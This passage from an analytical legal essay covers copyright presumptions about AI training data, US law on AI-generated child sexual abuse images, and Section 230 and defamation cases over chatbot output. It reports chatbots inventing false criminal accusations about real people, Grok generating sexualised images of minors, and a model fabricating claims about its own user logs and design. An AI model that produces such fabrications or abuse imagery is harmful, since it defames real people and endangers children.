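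*Amendement N°AC5*, proposed by the deputy Ludmann (2026), would have given authors a claim against the provider when an output came close enough to their style to confuse the public. A court could apply such a rule without knowing or inferring what was in the training data, but the rule would need its own justification because copyright does not normally protect style. The committee left the amendment out of the text it approved.

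### Presumptions that depend on disclosure

On 10 March 2026, the European Parliament adopted a resolution on copyright and generative AI by 460 votes to 71, with 88 abstentions (Szczepanski, 2026, *AI and copyright*). The resolution calls for a presumption with a different trigger. According to the official summary, *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence*, courts would presume that a provider used protected works when it has not fully met its transparency obligations. The provider could rebut the presumption, but would have to pay reasonable legal costs if the rights holder won.

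Under this version, an author would not have to show that any output resembled their work, so the rule would not rely on inferring use from output. It would presume use because the provider had withheld information, much as a court may draw conclusions against a party that destroys documents. The presumption would sometimes be wrong about a particular work, but a provider could avoid it by disclosing its data. The French bill gives providers less incentive to disclose, because a provider that disclosed everything could still face a claim based on resemblance and would have to point to its disclosures in reply.

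The resolution's presumption would cover use in training, in retrieval and in "inferencing", which means running the finished model. The last item is harder to interpret. A model that runs without retrieval does not open any training documents, so presuming that it uses them at that stage could reflect the lookup version. The drafters may equally have meant works that users upload, or wanted to leave no gap. The list is too brief to show which explanation is right.

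The resolution is not binding. Only the European Commission can propose EU legislation, and its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026) welcomes the resolution, but this does not commit the Commission to proposing a presumption.

In the United States, Senator Peter Welch and colleagues from both parties introduced a similar bill, the TRAIN Act, in July 2025. A copyright owner who believed in good faith that a developer had trained on their work could obtain a subpoena for the training records. If the developer did not comply, a court would presume that it had copied the work, though the developer could rebut this. The owner's good-faith belief might come from backward inference, for instance from a chatbot's imitation of their style, but if they were wrong, the developer would only have to search its records. This seems a better use of weak evidence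 than the French bill's, because resemblance would justify a request for the records, which would then show whether the developer had used the work.

Other American measures do not depend on outputs. Also in July 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed letting people sue companies that train AI on their copyrighted works or personal data without express consent. A California law in force since January 2026 requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, including whether it contains copyrighted material. Neither the French bill nor any of these American measures would make a developer name the works behind each output, the requirement that would most clearly assume the collage version is true. Consent and disclosure rules for training assume only the undisputed fact that developers copy works to train on them.

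### The Copyright Office and the learning analogy

In its 2025 report on training, the US Copyright Office rejected developers' argument that training is fair use because people may also learn from the works they read. First, fair use does not excuse everything people do to learn, so a student could not copy every book in a library for their education. Second, people retain imperfect impressions of what they read, shaped by their own personality and experience, whereas training starts from perfect copies that a computer can analyse almost instantly.

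The first reason is stronger, because it would hold even if models learned exactly as people do. The second needs more care, because the perfect copies are in the developer's dataset and the finished model retains few of them. A reader who took "perfect copies" to describe the finished model would replace the learning analogy with the copying belief. The Office avoided this with its work-by-work test for memorisation.

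The Office did not recommend a presumption of use or a consent rule, and advised the government to let the licensing market develop without intervention for now. Its objection to the learning analogy helped it decide when training needs a licence, but it based its policy advice on whether authors and developers could agree on licences themselves.

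## Criminal law on AI-generated images of child sexual abuse

In US criminal law, whether possessing an image is a crime can depend on how the image was made. Legislatures are allowed to ban photographs of child sexual abuse mainly because someone abused a child to make them. Image generators do not normally paste photographs together, so prosecutors have needed other grounds for punishing people over generated images.

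### Why origin matters in US law

The opinion in *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (Law.co, 2026) traces the rules through several Supreme Court decisions. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Court held that a state cannot punish someone merely for possessing obscene material at home. Material is obscene if an average person would find that it appeals to a prurient interest, it shows sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and it has no serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. The constitutional right to free speech does not protect obscene material outside the home.

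In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court held that governments can ban sexual images of children even when the images are not obscene. The Court reasoned that making them abuses a child, circulating them harms the child again, and selling them gives people a motive for more abuse. In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), it allowed states to punish possession at home, because Ohio was trying to protect victims rather than control what people think.

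In 1996 Congress banned any image that "appears to be" of a minor in a sexual situation, including computer-generated ones. The Supreme Court struck down the ban in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002) because it covered images that involved no real child and were not necessarily obscene. The government had argued that offenders could use virtual images to seduce children, that the images encouraged abuse, that they sustained the market for real ones, and that prosecutors would struggle to tell virtual images from real ones. The justices rejected all four arguments. In response to the market argument, they reasoned that few people would risk prosecution for abusing a child if a computer image would sell just as well.

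In 2003 Congress passed a narrower law against obscene images of minors, which applies even if the minor does not exist. A separate federal ban covers innocent pictures of real children that someone has altered to look sexual. Nobody challenged that ban in the 2002 case, but the Court remarked that such pictures affect the interests of real children.

| Sexual image | Main ground for punishing production or distribution | Possession at home |
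|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a real child's abuse | Harm to the child, whether or not the image is obscene | Can be a crime |
| Altered picture of a real child | Harm to the child in the picture | Federal law bans it; the Supreme Court did not rule on the ban in 2002 |
| Obscene image of a child who does not exist | Obscenity | Protected under the 2026 *Anderegg* ruling |
| Image of a child who does not exist that is not obscene | None, under the 2002 ruling | Protected |

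### Recent prosecutions

In *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), the Seventh Circuit applied these rules to AI-generated images. Federal prosecutors in Wisconsin charged Anderegg with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images of minors, and with sending such images to a minor. The prosecutors conceded that the images did not depict a real child and that nobody could link them to one. On 25 August 2026, the court upheld the dismissal of the possession charge because Anderegg had allegedly kept the images at home. The other three charges remain.

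The government repeated the arguments that had failed in 2002. It added that generated images had become much harder to distinguish from photographs, so investigators might waste time searching for children who do not exist. The judges had misgivings about applying the old precedent to new technology but held that only the Supreme Court could change it. The 2002 decision had left room for stronger evidence that virtual images lead to abuse, but the judges found that the government had not supplied any. They also read the research themselves and found it inconclusive.

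Because of the government's concession, the court did not have to consider whether generated images derive from real abuse. In a separate opinion, which Judge Kolar joined, Judge Lee cited a finding that a major training dataset contained hundreds of abuse images. He suggested that the market for generated images might increase demand for real ones "on which the AI models can train". If so, the reasoning in *Osborne* might apply. He added that there was too little evidence in the case to decide this.

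Judge Lee's argument needs evidence that people seek out abuse images to train models, but it does not depend on the belief that outputs contain pieces of abuse photographs. The images in large datasets are weak evidence of such demand, because companies collected them automatically from the web, apparently without anyone seeking them out. A developer who deliberately collected such images would fit the argument much better, but that is already a crime.

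A better argument for revisiting the 2002 ruling comes from Justice Thomas, who thought at the time that the government might have a compelling interest in regulating a narrow category of lawful images if technology made it impossible to prove that unlawful ones showed real children. His argument depends on what the images look like, not on how a model produces them. The objection is that such a law would punish some people whose images harmed nobody to make it easier to convict others, which the majority refused to allow.

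Two commentators at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, also want the Supreme Court to revisit the subject. Lyons (2026) argues in *Court Decision Shines Light on AI-Generated Child Pornography* that the 2002 justices could not have imagined generated images on this scale and that their reasoning needs reconsidering. Calvert (2026) thinks, in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, that *Anderegg* shows the Court needs to clarify the law on both obscenity and child sexual abuse images.

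Prosecutors can still win convictions without proving that a real child was involved. In *United States v. Eddie Seaton*, the Eighth Circuit upheld a conviction for receiving obscene anime images, because the right to free speech does not protect obscenity, whether the children depicted are real or fictional. The ruling does not directly conflict with *Anderegg*, which concerned only possession at home. In March 2026, Seaton's lawyers asked the Supreme Court to take the case, stressing that the drawing involved "no real or real looking person" (Hall and Carpenter, 2026, *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*).

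The Justice Department (2026) reports that in June 2026 a Missouri jury took about 50 minutes to convict a man named Koppenhaver of receiving images of real children and of using AI to produce obscene images that depicted female celebrities as minors. Prosecutors did not need the theory that generated images contain real abuse photographs, because obscenity law covered the AI images and the other images showed real children.

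### Do officials assume that outputs derive from abuse images?

In September 2023, 54 attorneys general of US states and territories wrote to Congress about AI and child exploitation. The National Association of Attorneys General, which coordinated the letter, credits it with prompting a 2024 bill to create an expert commission. In a later letter supporting the bill, attorneys general said they hoped the commission would lead to "appropriate safety measures and updates to existing laws". Creating a commission to study the problem requires no particular belief about how generators work.

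The copying belief is easier to see in the case made for the PROACTIV AI Data Act, which Senators John Cornyn and Andy Kim introduced in July 2025. Cornyn's announcement, *Cornyn, Kim Introduce Bill to Combat AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025), cites Stanford University researchers who found more than 3,000 entries of likely abuse material in LAION-5B. It calls this troubling partly because "many products and tools now have content from which to draw" when users ask for new abuse images. Taken literally, this is close to the lookup version of the copying belief, but it could also be a loose way of saying that the training data influenced the weights. In his own statement, Cornyn says more carefully that screening would "mitigate the risk".

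The U.S. Senate's *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025* (2025) would have a federal standards agency publish a voluntary framework for finding, removing and reporting abuse images in training data. The framework would apply only to data gathered by automated crawlers or scraping tools. Developers who followed it would be protected from lawsuits over the screening, unless they had behaved recklessly or worse. The protection would not cover what their models generate. The latest action listed in Legilist's *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025* is the bill's referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day senators introduced it.

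An illegal output does not by itself prove that the developer held illegal images, because a model can combine concepts it learned separately from lawful pictures. A developer could therefore remove every illegal image from its data and still have a model capable of producing illegal output. An output is stronger evidence when it closely matches a particular known photograph, but the user may have supplied that photograph.

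### A mistake about the statistics

Cornyn's announcement also says that AI-generated material had "proliferated at an alarming rate", with nearly half a million incidents of AI-related abuse material reported in six months. The figure came from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which receives reports from technology companies. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* explains that about 380,000 of the 485,000 reports came from Amazon, and that none of Amazon's reports concerned generated images. Amazon had scanned its training data for matches with known photographs of real victims and ticked a box marked "Generative AI". At least 78 per cent of the reports therefore concerned training data, though newspapers and senators had taken them as evidence of what AI models were generating.

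The correct figures support the bill better than the mistaken ones did, because the bill would encourage other companies to do what Amazon was doing. They still need care, because Amazon admitted that it set its scanner to flag too much, which produced many false positives (*Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material*, a Bloomberg report in The Star, 2026).

Pfefferkorn also concluded that there were very few reports of generated abuse images, but this may be an overstatement. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* breaks down the reports for all of 2025 by type.

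| Type of report, 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Amazon's reports, with no information investigators could act on | 1.1 million |
| Abuse images that other companies found in training data | more than 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated abuse images | more than 7,000 |
| Users trying to generate abuse images from a file and a written request | more than 30,000 |
| Users applying AI to an abuse file without a written request | more than 145,000 |
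| Other AI-related exploitation, such as chats | more than 3,000 |
| Connection to AI unclear | more than 133,000 |

Only the third row clearly counts generated images. The next two rows are far larger and bring the total reports about offenders to more than 182,000. In both, the user supplied a file, so an output may be connected to a real child through the user's own material, whatever the model learned in training. NCMEC also identified more than 275 direct victims of AI-generated abuse images in 2024 and 2025, and in many cases the offender already had access to the child.

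### Reasons to screen training data anyway

Developers have good reasons to remove abuse images from training data, even though removal cannot guarantee safe output. The images are records of real crimes, and each copy continues the harm described in *Ferber*. Image generators also memorise some training pictures, so a model could reproduce an image of an actual victim. Training on such images may also make a model more likely to produce new ones, even if the model does not look anything up.

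The Star reports that Google and OpenAI also found suspected abuse images in their training data and reported them. Amazon says it removed such images from its own data before training and knows of no case in which its models generated any. Its scanner compared files with a database of known images, so it would miss uncatalogued ones. NCMEC complained that Amazon did not disclose where the images came from, which prevented police from tracing them.

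### Lawsuits that allege illegal training data

Victims have started to sue developers for allegedly training models on images of their abuse. A woman sued xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in federal court in California on 26 August 2026, according to the Daily Journal's *Survivor says xAI trained Grok on her childhood abuse images* (2026). She says that xAI trained its chatbot, Grok, on images of her abuse and that Grok has produced new ones depicting her. She proposes to represent thousands of other victims.

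According to the complaint, as reported in CyberScoop's *Former sexual abuse victims say Grok used their images, videos*, Grok's terms treat anything posted on X, Musk's social network, as training material, and investigators have found her images there. This evidence for the training claim concerns what xAI collected rather than what Grok produces, but it is incomplete because xAI might have filtered those images out. The complaint is worded cautiously on this point, in a passage beginning "If such material entered training", quoted in Gizmodo's *Grok Not Only Generates Child Porn but Was Also Trained On It*.

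The allegation that Grok generated recognisable images of her is stronger evidence than abusive output in general, because a model recombining general concepts would not normally produce one particular person. However, a user could have uploaded her picture. Records of what users submitted would help the court decide between the two explanations, and xAI should have better access to them than she does.

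Other claims against xAI depend less on the training data. Michigan Public (2026) reports that two plaintiffs joined three Tennessee teenagers in a class action in July. Their lawyers, Lieff Cabraser, say that someone used Grok to generate abuse images from the new plaintiffs' family photographs. If so, the images depict real children, and the harm to them would be the same whatever xAI trained on. In the amended complaint, the plaintiffs also accuse Stability AI of training models on abuse material and releasing them without adequate safeguards. The safeguards claim could succeed even if the training claim failed.

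An earlier complaint put more weight on the data. According to Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit*, it alleged that xAI, unlike Google and OpenAI, did not use standard methods to filter sexual and abusive content from its training data, and that the lack of filtering was partly to blame for Grok's behaviour. Filtering might well have reduced the number of abusive images, but the plaintiffs would need evidence that it would have prevented the particular images they complain about.

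### Laws aimed at the output or the tool

A law against the output avoids these questions of proof. Under the 2003 obscenity statute, prosecutors already need to show only what an image depicts and what the defendant did with it, not what a model was trained on. A House bill, the Protecting Our Children in an AI World Act of 2025, would prohibit child pornography produced using AI. The law firm Steptoe, which tracks federal AI legislation, lists it as introduced. If the bill covered images that are not obscene and involve no real child, it would have the same constitutional problem as the 1996 ban.

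Public officials have also pressed companies over what their models generate. The National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG) describes an estimate that Grok produced three million sexualised images in eleven days from December 2025 into January 2026, about 23,000 of them depicting children. In response, 35 attorneys general urged xAI to adopt safeguards immediately. This demand makes sense whether or not xAI trained Grok on abuse images.

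Other laws regulate the tools used to make the images. The UK government's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in 2025, included an offence of making, possessing or supplying an image generator made or adapted to create child sexual abuse images. The offence depends on the tool's purpose, so lawful training data would not be a defence. But a test of purpose would probably not cover a general chatbot whose developer had been careless.

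Minnesota's new law could apply to such a chatbot. CyberScoop reports that the law bans "nudification" technology and imposes a $500,000 fine each time someone uses an AI tool to generate a sexually explicit image or make an existing one explicit. Musk sued the state's attorney general in July 2026, arguing that the ban violates the right to free speech. The ban would be easier to defend if courts read it as covering only images of real people who did not consent, rather than every explicit image.

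Laws on outputs and tools fit the technical facts better than rules that treat clean training data as proof of a safe model, or an illegal image as proof of illegal training data. Developers should also have to screen their training data, as a duty to the children in the photographs. To find out whether a model can produce illegal images, a developer would have to test the model as well as its data. The PROACTIV bill would protect developers who search datasets but not those who test outputs, even though a successful test could itself create an illegal image.

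## Defamation and platform immunity: is chatbot output someone else's content?

The belief that generative models copy their training data helps people who sue developers for copyright infringement. In US defamation cases it could help the developers instead, because a federal statute usually protects an online service that only passes on what someone else wrote.

### What Section 230 protects

Congress passed Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act in 1996. Under it, Reason magazine explains, a user who defames someone on Facebook is responsible, and Facebook's owner, Meta, is not. According to Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta*, a defendant seeking this immunity must show that it provides or uses an interactive computer service, that the claim would treat it as the publisher or speaker of the information, and that another "information content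 provider" supplied that information.

Section 230 disputes about chatbots mostly concern who supplied the information. Anyone "responsible, in whole or in part" for creating or developing it counts as a content provider, so a company that helped create a false statement cannot claim immunity because someone else also contributed. Section 230 does not limit intellectual property law, so developers cannot use it against copyright claims.

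Suppose a blogger falsely writes that a dentist has lost her licence. If chatbots looked up and copied existing text, as some people believe, a chatbot asked about the dentist would repeat the blogger's sentence. Its maker would then have much the same claim to immunity as a search engine that displayed the sentence, and the dentist would have to sue the blogger. But if the chatbot composes its own sentence, its maker is at least partly responsible for creating it.

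The collage version helps defendants less. One web page might accurately report that a dentist won an award, and another that a different dentist with the same name lost her licence. A system that joined the two reports would produce a false statement that neither author made. A court applied similar reasoning to LiveRamp, a company that sells dossiers on people. It treated LiveRamp as a content provider because the company was responsible for creating the dossiers, the law professor Eric Goldman reports in *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* (2026).

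### Arguments for and against immunity

In February 2023 the Supreme Court heard argument in *Gonzalez v. Google LLC* (2023), a case about whether Section 230 covers algorithms that recommend content. Justice Neil Gorsuch said that AI now generates poetry and polemics, which go beyond "picking, choosing, analyzing, or digesting content" and are not protected. The Washington Examiner's *AI chatbots aren't protected by Section 230, Gorsuch says* presents this as his view. But his next words were "Let's assume that's right", so VentureBeat's *Could Big Tech be liable for generative AI output?* is more accurate in treating the remark as a hypothetical. The Court decided the case without ruling on Section 230.

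Gorsuch took his list of verbs from the statute, which covers services whose software can pick, choose, analyse or digest content. The list defines which services can claim immunity, but it does not settle whose content a particular sentence is. This weakens the argument a developer could make that Congress foresaw tools like chatbots because they digest what other people have written.

Chris Cox and Ron Wyden, who wrote Section 230, both think it does not cover generative AI. Magzter's *Does Section 230 Protect AI* quotes Cox, a former Republican congressman, telling The Washington Post in 2023 that to be immune, a service "must not have contributed to the creation or development of the content". *The Statutory Framework* attributes the same conclusion to Wyden, a senator. Courts give little weight to what legislators say about a law decades later, but Cox's reason follows the statute's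 wording closely.

Most scholars think Section 230 does not protect chatbot output. In Lawfare's podcast *Does Section 230 Protect ChatGPT?*, Matt Perault of the University of North Carolina argued against immunity, and Jess Miers of Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, argued for it. Supporters of immunity compare a chatbot to a sophisticated search engine that only responds to users' requests. A related argument is that chatbots "remix" information from their training data. The Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* replies that this defence should fail when the false claim did not exist anywhere before the chatbot produced it.

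The same article cites the law professor Eugene Volokh, who points out that people also form sentences by rearranging words and patterns they have encountered, and they are still liable for defamation. Comparing a model to a human reader may help a developer in a copyright case, but it hurts the developer in a defamation case, because a person who misremembers a book and accuses someone of a crime has no immunity.

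### A ruling on AI-written advertisements

In March 2026 Richard Seeborg, a federal judge in California, ruled on Section 230 in two lawsuits against Meta by people who had lost money in stock scams advertised on its platforms. Eric Goldman's blog post *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026) compares the rulings. In *Suddeth*, the investors complained that Meta's algorithms had spread the advertisements, and the judge held that Section 230 protected Meta because the scammers alone had created the content. In *Bouck*, the investors alleged that Meta's AI tool had written some of the false text, and the judge refused to dismiss the case under Section 230.

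The *Bouck* ruling is relevant to the argument that a chatbot only responds to its user. Judge Seeborg accepted that Meta's tool would not have produced the text without the scammers' request, but wrote, "that language is still the creation of Meta". Goldman suggests the ruling could be read to mean that Section 230 does not cover new text but may still cover text that a system repeats word for word from its index or from the user.

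It is a limited precedent because it rested on untested allegations, and in June the judge dismissed the case because federal securities law did not allow it. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026), a July summary of an article by two of the firm's lawyers, describes courts as increasingly reluctant to apply Section 230 at this early stage.

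### Quotation and retrieval

The difficult cases are those where a chatbot's output comes partly from someone else. The table applies the statute's wording to several kinds of false output.

| Output | Who supplied the false statement | Developer's claim to immunity |
|---|---|---|
| Exact quotation from a retrieved web page | The page's author | Strong |
| Faithful paraphrase of a false web page | The author made the claim, and the model worded it | Disputed |
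| A claim that none of the retrieved pages makes | The model | Weak |
| A memorised passage, repeated word for word | The original author | Arguable, but hard to prove |
| A user's accusation, with invented details added | The user, except for the added details | Strong for the accusation, weak for the details |

The paraphrase is the hardest case. If the chatbot rewrote the blogger's sentence as "the dentist no longer has a licence", the developer's system would have chosen every word, but the falsehood would still be the blogger's. A court that asked who chose the words would deny immunity, while one that asked who made the statement defamatory might grant it. The second approach seems better, because otherwise a developer could gain immunity by copying the sentence exactly and lose it by rewording the same claim.

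Claiming immunity for memorised text could also embarrass a developer that has argued in copyright cases that its models do not store such text. The developer would have to show that the model had reproduced a particular author's statement. This could sometimes be true, but the developer would need to find the passage in its training data to prove it.

### Lawsuits over Google's AI summaries

Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, use retrieval, which raises the question of whether an answer with links is still the websites' content. In LG München I (2026), the Munich court that had ruled on the song lyrics held that an Overview was Google's own content. Users had searched for a German publisher together with the word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The Overviews answered "yes" and connected the publisher with other companies' subscription traps.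 The main source they linked to, a law firm's article, did not mention the publisher.

Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information. The court disagreed because the Overviews used their own wording and structure and, above all, contained claims that appeared in none of the linked pages. Google also argued that some complaints came from customer reviews, but the court held that Google had made these its own by rewording them. In Germany, even a paraphrase may therefore count as the company's statement. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, considers the theory of liability unusual, although the falsehood was ordinary.

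The ruling concerns the EU's rules for hosting services and German rules for search engines, which generally require a company to act only after someone reports a clear violation. It does not interpret Section 230. Connor reports for the broadcaster DW that Google planned to appeal.

American plaintiffs make similar allegations. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar contractor, lost customers who had read on Google that the state attorney general had sued it. The attorney general had never sued the company. The complaint alleges that none of the pages Google cited contained the claim, according to Libertarian Guide's *Large Libel Models*, and the company put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million. In January 2026 a federal judge found that Google had asked too late to move the case from state to federal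 court (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). The ruling did not decide who was responsible for the AI-generated summary.

In another case, James Keene, a former FBI operative, alleges that Overviews falsely described him as serving a life sentence "according to Wikipedia". He says the Wikipedia article contained no such claim. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that a federal judge in Illinois let part of his case proceed in September and that he filed an amended complaint in October. If he is right about the article, the attribution would have given readers good reason to think Google had looked the claim up.

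### The reasonable reader in *Walters v. OpenAI*

Defamation law also depends on what readers believe about chatbots. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) quotes the Georgia rule that a statement is defamatory only if a reader could reasonably understand it as "describing actual facts about the plaintiff". Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI over an answer ChatGPT gave to a journalist, Fred Riehl, who had asked it to summarise a lawsuit involving a gun-rights foundation. The answer falsely stated that the plaintiffs in that lawsuit had accused Walters of embezzling from the foundation.

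Judge Cason ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. She found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact. Riehl had seen ChatGPT invent answers before and had received repeated warnings about errors. The American Enterprise Institute adds that ChatGPT's replies included warnings that it could not open the link he had supplied and had no information about the period when the lawsuit began. Riehl did not believe the accusation, and within 90 minutes he knew it was false.

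Walters would have lost anyway. Eric Goldman's blog post *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* explains that Walters had no evidence that OpenAI was careless and conceded that he had suffered no actual damages. Judge Cason also rejected his argument that OpenAI was negligent to release a product it knew would make mistakes, because that rule would make developers liable for every error, no matter how much care they took. Goldman warns that such a weak case offers limited guidance, and that lawsuits of this kind would be pointless if general disclaimers were always enough.

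Few readers know as much as Riehl did. In the Searchlight poll, 45 per cent of American adults said a chatbot looks up its answers in a database. A notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes would not correct that belief. Someone who held it might suppose the database was out of date or misspelled a name, but would still think an accusation of embezzlement must have had a source. A warning that the system can invent accusations against real people would be more useful.

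The belief that a chatbot looks up its answers can help either side in a defamation case, depending on who holds it. A judge who believed it would be more likely to grant the developer immunity, but readers who believe it are more likely to take false output as fact, which helps the person suing. Developers also have difficulty arguing both that a chatbot only relays what others have written and that everyone knows it makes things up. In Munich, Google argued that its AI Overviews displayed other people's information and that users knew not to trust AI blindly. The court answered that an Overview would be much less useful if users had to check every link.

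### Should polls count as evidence?

Courts could reasonably consider surveys of what people believe about chatbots. Judges in US trademark cases already accept surveys on whether consumers confuse two brands. Surveys could also help because a judge who has just heard experts explain how language models work may overestimate what other people know.

The main objection is that the reasonable reader is a legal standard rather than an average, so a common belief can still be careless. But it is hard to call a belief careless when nearly half the public chooses it and the product gives confident answers, sometimes with links.

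The Searchlight poll is also weak evidence because it apparently had no "not sure" option and because it did not ask whether people would believe an accusation. A court should therefore treat its 45 per cent figure as background and give more weight to a survey about the output in dispute.

Such a survey could show people the chatbot's answer with its original on-screen warnings and ask whether it states that the plaintiff had been accused of a crime. Other randomly chosen groups could see the answer without warnings, or with a plain explanation that the chatbot composes its answers and may invent facts. If the original warnings made little difference, a developer could not easily rely on them.

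### What a chatbot reveals about itself

A different folk theory, that a chatbot can report accurately on itself, appeared in the activist Robert Starbuck's Delaware lawsuit over false accusations of sexual assault and other crimes. He alleges that Google's AI admitted that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users and that Google had designed it to harm people whose politics its executives disliked. In July, Judge Adams refused to dismiss the case (*Starbuck v. Google LLC*, 2026). She thought it possible that the AI tracked its users, understood its own programming and had reported both accurately.

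This resembles the lookup version, applied to the company's own records. A language model has no access to usage logs or design documents unless a developer supplies them, and a precise number is not evidence that it consulted any. A model can generate "2,843,917 users" as easily as a false accusation. Google similarly objected that Starbuck was asking the court to trust an AI he had accused of routinely lying.

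The judge's caution is easier to defend on procedural grounds. At this stage, Delaware courts ask only whether a claim is possible, and she left the question open until the parties had exchanged evidence. Starbuck also alleged that two people had approached him about the false claims, and that he had notified Google's legal department before the statements he sued over. Those allegations would probably have been enough at this stage without the supposed admissions. At trial, Google's logs would be far better evidence than those admissions.

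Google did not argue Section 230 in its motion. Character.AI, a chatbot company, did not argue it either in a lawsuit that Fortune (2025) discusses, though it raised several other defences. Their lawyers may doubt that the argument would succeed, but a defendant can also have tactical reasons for leaving a defence out.

### Did the copying belief influence these rules?

Congress wrote Section 230 in 1996, so its text cannot reflect beliefs about today's chatbots. The courts in *Bouck* and the Munich case both emphasised that the company's system had produced new statements. Their reasoning fits the technical evidence and does not rely on the belief that chatbots copy existing text.

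The Munich result can also be justified without relying on how a model works. If Google were responsible only for obvious violations, victims of less obvious falsehoods might have nobody to sue, since the owners of the linked websites never made the claims. Section 230 normally leaves a victim able to sue the original author, but an accusation invented by a chatbot has no such author.

In 2023 Senator Josh Hawley proposed the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, which would have excluded generative AI from the statute's protection. Congress did not pass it. Such a ban would deny immunity for invented claims whether or not a court believed that models copy. But if it covered every output, it would also remove immunity when a chatbot accurately quoted a web page, while a search engine that displayed the same sentence would keep it. A narrower bill could deny immunity only when the developer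 cannot identify another person who made the statement.
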